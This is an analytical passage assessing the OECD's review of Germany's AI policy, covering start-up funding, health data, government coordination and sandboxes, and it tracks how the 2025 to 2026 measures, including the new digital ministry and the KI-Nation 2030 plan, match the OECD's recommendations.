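Germany had about 3,000 active AI start-ups in 2021, up from around 1,200 in 2007. Some 41.5% of AI start-ups come out of academic research, compared with 2.4% of all German start-ups. Venture capital for German AI start-ups rose from USD 758 million in 2018 to USD 3.7 billion in 2022. The OECD puts the American level of venture capital at 14 times the German level and the Chinese level at 5 times.

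Those multiples are smaller per head. The United States has about four times as many people as Germany, so it invests about three and a half times as much per head. China invests less than a third as much per head as Germany. The comparison with the United Kingdom and Israel is more worrying, because both invest more in total than Germany despite having fewer inhabitants, far fewer in Israel's case. The amounts also depend on what counts as an AI company, since the OECD's examples of venture-backed German firms include an insurance business and a supplier of solar energy systems.

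A low venture capital total does not prove a shortage either. According to Christian Rammer's 2023 study, around half of German AI start-ups choose to do without venture capital, mainly because the founders want to keep control and have found enough money elsewhere. Most fund themselves mainly from their own revenue. But founders answer questions about funding with the German market in mind, and those who needed large sums may already have moved to the United States. The other half of the start-ups matters more for the OECD's argument, because a start-up that wants to grow very fast can rarely do so on revenue alone.

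Public support for start-ups is concentrated in their early stages. The EXIST programme helps university graduates and scientists found companies, although interviewees found its application process slow and too centralised. The funding gap comes later, when a company has a product but needs much more money to expand. The OECD suggests a public fund for the growth phase of science-based start-ups, modelled on France's EUR 3 billion programme for 2019 to 2025, and tax relief for investors who make losses. It also suggests that the government could require pension funds and insurers to put a share of their money into venture capital or similar funds for innovative firms. This requirement would probably raise the most money, but it would also expose savers to risks that their funds now avoid.

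Government contracts could help start-ups without a new fund. Public bodies often demand a minimum turnover, a certain number of employees and a list of past clients, which a young company can't provide. Since 2009 German law has allowed public bodies to make innovation a criterion, but many purchasing offices know little about the option. The OECD recommends a study of what keeps start-ups from bidding and guidelines that give them an equal chance.

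### Healthcare and the environment

In healthcare the data problem is mainly legal and organisational. In a 2022 OECD comparison of 23 countries, Germany ranked 18th for governing health datasets and last for linking information about the same patients from different sources. The OECD blames cautious readings of data protection law, differing rules in the Länder and incompatible technical standards. The law permits some uses for the public good without defining the term, so officials tend to refuse requests or release data that is too summarised to train AI on. Patients seem less of an obstacle. In one survey, 70% thought doctors should have the support of AI, though 23% were afraid of it. The OECD recommends clear guidance on using health data for research and AI, a strategy for common standards with financial incentives and someone accountable for it, and a say for patients and medical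 staff in designing AI systems. The ranking is good evidence of a problem, but the OECD's explanation rests more on interviews and a few studies.

The OECD is more positive about AI for environmental purposes, where it considers Germany ahead of most countries. The environment ministry planned to spend EUR 150 million over five years on projects such as resource-efficient AI and a support centre for SMEs, and other ministries and several Länder have their own programmes. But the OECD bases this assessment partly on the number of initiatives that governments report, which doesn't measure emissions saved. It also finds that the German projects are often unconnected and lack secure long-term funding. It recommends closer cooperation, a few priority sectors, more training and a wider focus that includes biodiversity and the reuse of materials. It also recommends measuring what AI itself consumes.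 German data centres used about 17 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity in 2021, about 3.3% of the national supply, and on current trends could use 28 billion by 2030. Nobody knows how much of that is due to AI, so it is too early to say whether AI in Germany saves more energy than it uses.

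## Checking political coordination and what the government did

The way Germany divides responsibility for AI creates some of the obstacles that companies and hospitals face, such as data rules that differ between the Länder. It also left the federal AI, data and digital strategies poorly linked. Separate ministries ran them, and according to the OECD none had the authority to coordinate the others, so ministries could duplicate work or pursue conflicting policies.

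### Who decides about AI in government

Public bodies also decide for themselves how to use AI in their daily work. One German authority, for example, uses it to check the university enrolment certificates that parents submit when they apply for child assistance. The system estimates whether the certificate is valid, checks that it belongs to the right child and semester, and suggests a decision for a staff member to approve. German officials told the OECD that only people may make the final decision on important matters. Beyond that, ministries could have different rules on whether, when and how to use AI, and some had solid guidelines while others had no formal approach.

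The OECD thought the interior ministry should provide common guidance. The ministry planned to do so in 2024 through BeKI, a new advice centre for AI in public administration. But the centre was behind schedule, and it was unclear how the interior ministry and the other ministries would share responsibility. In the meantime, ministries had few ways to coordinate apart from twice-yearly events to discuss AI projects. However, every ministry had opened a data lab staffed with experts, and several interviewees considered the labs a success.

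The evidence for these findings is thin in places. To support its claim that ministries have different rules, the OECD cites an article in the business newspaper *Handelsblatt* rather than comparing the rules itself. It also cites a 2021 survey by the federal audit office in which a lack of in-house expertise was the biggest obstacle to using AI. Interior ministry officials replied that this might no longer be true, because the government had since trained staff and hired experts. Still, officials did not dispute that coordination was weak, and told the OECD they were working on it.

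Outsiders could not easily see what the government was doing with AI. It published a list of nearly 80 current and planned uses at more than 35 public bodies only after the opposition asked for one in parliament. The OECD recommends a public, searchable register that the government keeps up to date. It also recommends basic AI training for civil servants who need it, and suggests that Germany consider assessing the risks of AI systems before authorities start using them, as Canada does for automated decisions.

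Germany's international standing again depends on the measure. The consulting firm Oxford Insights ranked it eighth of 193 countries in 2023 for the government's capacity to use AI in public administration. But that rank is a poor guide to the service citizens get at their local office, because German public services tend to be less digitised than those of comparable countries. Germany is also below the OECD average for the availability of government data.

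The OECD review shows fairly well that the policies of the Länder overlap with the federal government's. Five of the 16 Länder had their own AI strategies, the other 11 covered AI in their innovation or digital strategies, and 15 gave priority to bringing AI into use, which is also a federal aim. But the review also found that cooperation between the Länder and the federal government was limited.

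The claim that most Länder lack the expertise to run regulatory sandboxes is weaker, because the OECD gives no count or source for it. Expertise does seem to vary between Länder. In its later country note, the OECD describes a network of 13 universities in Hesse and a council of 21 AI experts that advises the Bavarian government. Smaller Länder may struggle to match these, though a university network does not necessarily help an official who has to approve a trial.

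The OECD believes civil society has little say because employers' associations and trade unions usually take the available seats. Environmental and minority groups are only marginally involved. This is a drawback of the worker involvement that the OECD praises elsewhere. Unions can speak for people whose employer uses AI, but not necessarily for people whose benefit applications an authority has processed with AI.

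### Advice on leadership and sandboxes

The OECD's main remedy is a body in the Federal Chancellery that would oversee the AI strategy and connect it with data and digital policy. The idea makes sense, since ministries can ignore each other more easily than they can ignore the chancellor. But the OECD's four foreign examples support giving one office clear responsibility, not placing it in the chancellery in particular. Only the American office was part of the head of government's own staff, in the White House. The British office was part of a ministry, Spain's state secretary for AI reported to one, and the United Arab Emirates had a ministry for AI.

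The OECD also wants the strategy to focus on the sectors where AI is likely to matter most, with a roadmap for each. It names manufacturing, public administration, healthcare and environmental protection. These cover so much of the economy and the state that the list hardly narrows the strategy's focus. The OECD's model for such a roadmap, a British strategy for AI in health and social care, was still unfinished at the time.

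The OECD's advice on regulatory sandboxes is more practical. One sandbox in Hamburg tested an autonomous delivery robot for seven months. If a trial needs an exemption from the normal rules, a law must allow the exemption and an authority in the relevant Land must then grant it. Officials who have never handled such an application may well find it safer to refuse. The OECD therefore proposes a central team to help the authorities set up, supervise and evaluate sandboxes. Alternatively, it suggests moving the powers to the federal level, which the Länder would probably resist.

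Germany already had a handbook on sandboxes, a working group of the federal government and the Länder, and a network with over 1,000 members. The OECD does not explain why these had failed to spread expertise, so it is hard to say how much a central team would add. The economy ministry had proposed a central contact point for sandboxes in a July 2023 consultation paper, before the OECD finished its review, so if Germany creates one, the idea will not have come from the OECD alone.

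### First reactions

The research, economy and labour ministries each sent a state secretary, the rank below minister, to receive the review in Berlin on 11 June 2024. In a statement on the event published by the economy ministry, the government accepted that access to data could improve. It pointed to work already under way, including a new Data Institute and the implementation of two EU laws on data. The research ministry's state secretary, Sabine Döring, said the ministry's AI Action Plan was building on the progress the OECD had found. The government also said the review would help it set priorities for carrying out the AI strategy, but made no specific new promise.

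The statement does not mention a role for the Chancellery, the missing roadmap, the low budget or the weak cooperation with the Länder. It even lists "targeted state funding" among the strengths the OECD had recognised. Döring also overstated the evidence when she said that the OECD was confirming the positive impact of her ministry's policies, since nobody had robustly tested that impact. Governments rarely announce their own failings in press releases, so the omissions do not prove that the ministries rejected the advice.

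Germany Trade & Invest (GTAI), the agency that promotes the country to foreign investors, was even more enthusiastic. Its press release appears to be the text of wallstreet-online's *OECD Deems Germany "Global Leader" in Artificial Intelligence*, in which Germany earns praise for "vision" and "leadership" because it adopted an AI strategy early. In the policy chapter, people whom the OECD interviewed in 2023 feared that Germany lacked both. Both views can be true, since a country can start early and later lose direction, but an investor who read only the release would not learn about the interviewees' fears.

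In its paper for the 2025 federal election, Bitkom, by contrast, focused on the deficits. It cited an estimate that generative AI could add up to EUR 330 billion to Germany's gross value added if half of all companies used AI. Neither GTAI nor Bitkom was a neutral reader, because GTAI was trying to attract investors and Bitkom was making demands of the next government.

Nicola Brandt, head of the OECD's Berlin Centre, presented the review to the digital committee of the Bundestag, the federal parliament, on 6 November 2024 (OECD, *Hearing*, 2024). The governing coalition broke up that evening, and an early election followed in February 2025.

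The ministries that had commissioned the review thus lost most of the time they had for using it to update the strategy. But the collapse is only a partial excuse, because they had seen the preliminary recommendations in early 2023 and by then had already had the finished review for five months.

### A digital ministry and two laws

The new government under Chancellor Friedrich Merz created a federal ministry for digital affairs and state modernisation in May 2025. As the think tank Center for Data Innovation's *Germany's New Digital Ministry Will Make or Break the Government's AI Ambitions* (2025) explains, the ministry took over tasks from across the government:

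| Previously responsible | Task the digital ministry took over |
|---|---|
| Chancellery | Digital strategy |
| Economy ministry | Data policy and oversight of the digital economy |
| Interior ministry | Federal IT systems, digital services and parts of cybersecurity |
| Justice ministry | Implementation of the EU AI Act |
| Finance ministry | The government's central IT provider and federal cloud |
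| Transport ministry | Broadband and network planning |

This goes a long way towards solving the problem of separate digital and data policies. The OECD had proposed bringing AI policy into the Chancellery, but the government moved digital strategy out of it. The result is closer to the OECD's Spanish example than to its American one. The research and economy ministries still run their own programmes, so the new ministry does not control all AI policy.

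Coordination matters more now that the government has bigger plans for AI in its own offices. A Bundestag paper lists proposed uses in tax administration, the courts, digital identity and services for families, and automated data analysis by security authorities. People could lose money or their liberty because of mistakes in some of these areas, so common rules and a public register would be more useful now than in 2024.

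The OECD expected a federal law on regulatory sandboxes to take effect by 2025, but the coalition that had promised it in 2021 broke up before then. The federal AI roadmap of May 2026 includes more sandboxes, according to Plattform Lernende Systeme, but this promise does not give Länder authorities a general legal basis or the staff to run them.

In June 2026 the Bundestag voted on the law that implements the EU AI Act in Germany. The OECD review is a poor explanation for this law, because the EU requires every member state to supervise AI through national authorities, and Germany would have needed it whatever the OECD advised. The OECD's advice was broader. It wanted Germany to use its influence on EU regulation and on technical standards, where a German expert chaired the main European committee on AI.

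### The roadmap and the task force

The research ministry (BMFTR), which now also covers technology and space, published the roadmap as part of the government's innovation programme. The main goal in BMFTR (2026) is for Germany to generate 10% of its economic output with AI by 2030. Around half of manufacturing companies should use AI in their core processes by then. In the roadmap, Hightech Agenda Deutschland also sets a goal of having four times as many AI start-ups as in 2025.

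The OECD had found that the AI strategy lacked dated targets like these. Some are very ambitious. The number of AI start-ups would have to grow by about 32% a year to quadruple in five years, compared with about 7% a year between 2007 and 2021 on the OECD's figures. The manufacturing target is also harder to meet than it appears when compared with the 37% of all German firms that used AI in 2026, because using a chatbot to write letters would not count as using AI in a core process.

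Other targets are difficult to check. If engineers design a car with the help of AI, there is no obvious way to decide how much of its value to count towards the 10%. Another goal is a "substantial" increase in the number of German AI products, for which the roadmap has an indicator but no number. The roadmap also names five federal ministries, the Länder, businesses and universities as partners for that goal, so each can blame the others if the number of products doesn't grow.

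The Chancellery became more directly involved in the summer, when it decided to set up an AI task force whose first job was to take stock of what the government was already doing (*Bundesregierung gründet KI-Taskforce*, 2026). The task force began work on 2 July 2026 under Markus Richter, a state secretary in the digital ministry. Four months later, digital minister Karsten Wildberger presented its report, the KI-Nation 2030 plan, at the government's annual digital summit.

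Hesse (2026) reports in *Deutschland will zur KI-Nation werden* that the plan has 18 key measures and measurable targets. The measures cover the use of AI in business and government, computing infrastructure, access to advanced models, skilled workers, and safety and participation in society. The state secretaries are to meet at least every three months, and monitoring should show whether they need to change course. If the task force publishes the results, this would improve on the arrangement the OECD criticised, in which each ministry monitored its own measures.

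Menzel (2026), in *Kein Bericht, ein Arbeitsauftrag*, calls the plan the government's first joint AI roadmap. That is a little generous, since the research ministry's roadmap had set common goals for several ministries six months earlier. Germany now has two overlapping AI plans for 2030, despite the OECD's warning about overlap.

The most detailed criticism is *Mehr Bericht als echte Strategie* (2026) by Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie, a donation-funded digital rights group. The group's main complaints are that most of the measures were already government policy, that the new ones so far lack money or legal force, and that only ministries sat on the task force.

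The first complaint is a bit unfair, because the task force had orders to begin with a stocktake, and a list of existing programmes is useful when nobody has had an overview. But the ministries describe the next 12 to 18 months as decisive, and relabelling old programmes is a weak response to an emergency. The group's example is the planned AI safety institute, which the government had already announced. The group fears it could amount to a name and a few posts at the federal cybersecurity office.

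The complaint about money is more serious. The task force notes that the United States and China are each mobilising more for computing infrastructure than the EU's entire annual budget. Germany cannot match that, so a fairer test is whether each of the 18 measures has enough funding to meet its own target. Funding is more pressing because the target year of 2030 falls after the current parliamentary term, so the ministers who set the goals may not have to answer for missing them.

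Under the plan, Germany would secure access to the world's most capable AI models, which in practice means American ones, and support European models as a fallback. It would also develop specialised models for industries in which German firms have unusual data and know-how, and fund research into new kinds of AI and chips. The industrial models fit the OECD's advice to concentrate on chosen sectors. Relying on American suppliers fits less well with the views of the OECD's interviewees, who wanted heavy investment to make Germany technologically independent. Without much more money, however, access to foreign models is probably the realistic option for the next few years.

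The complaint about who wrote the plan matches the OECD's finding on civil society almost exactly. *Im Takt der Wirtschaft* (Leisegang, 2026), a commentary for the digital rights news site netzpolitik.org, adds that civil society was largely absent from the summit. *Ein Digitalminister auf Mission* (Menhard, 2026) also reports that the organisers either did not invite such groups or moved them to side events. Digital rights groups have an obvious interest in saying so, but a business association for open-source software also told Menhard that the summit had offered no positive vision of AI for the good of society. Germany seems to have moved backwards on this point since 2024, when the OECD found that unions and employers, at least, were involved.

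Leisegang also criticises the government for trying to loosen EU data protection law so that companies can train AI models on personal data. The OECD also thought data was too hard to obtain, but it wanted the authorities to develop procedures for sharing data within the existing law.

### What became of the main recommendations

The ministries' statement and the committee hearing, both from 2024, dealt directly with the review. There is no clear evidence linking the later measures to it. Critics had complained about the strategy's vague goals before the OECD did, and the government, worried about falling behind the United States and China, had its own reasons to act. The table therefore shows how far German policy in late 2026 matches the OECD's advice, whatever the cause.

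| OECD recommendation | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Oversee the AI strategy from the Chancellery | Partly done | The Chancellery set up the task force, but a state secretary from the digital ministry leads it |
| Publish roadmaps with steps, dates and targets | Partly done | Two plans for 2030 contain targets and indicators, but at least one goal has no number |
| Coordinate AI, data and digital policy | Partly done | The digital ministry combines data and digital policy, while other ministries still run AI programmes |
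| Concentrate on chosen sectors | Partly done | There is a target for manufacturing and a plan for specialised industrial models |
| Spend more on AI | Unknown | Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie finds too little money behind the new measures, but there is no total to compare with the earlier EUR 3.5 billion |
| Create a central team to help the Länder with sandboxes | Unknown | The 2026 roadmap promises more sandboxes, which is not the same as help for the authorities |
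| Give civil society a larger role | Not done | Only ministries sat on the task force, and few civil society groups took part in the 2026 summit |
| Open public computing power to start-ups and SMEs | Partly done | The AI factory in Jülich is meant for them too, but EU state aid rules limit what companies may do there |
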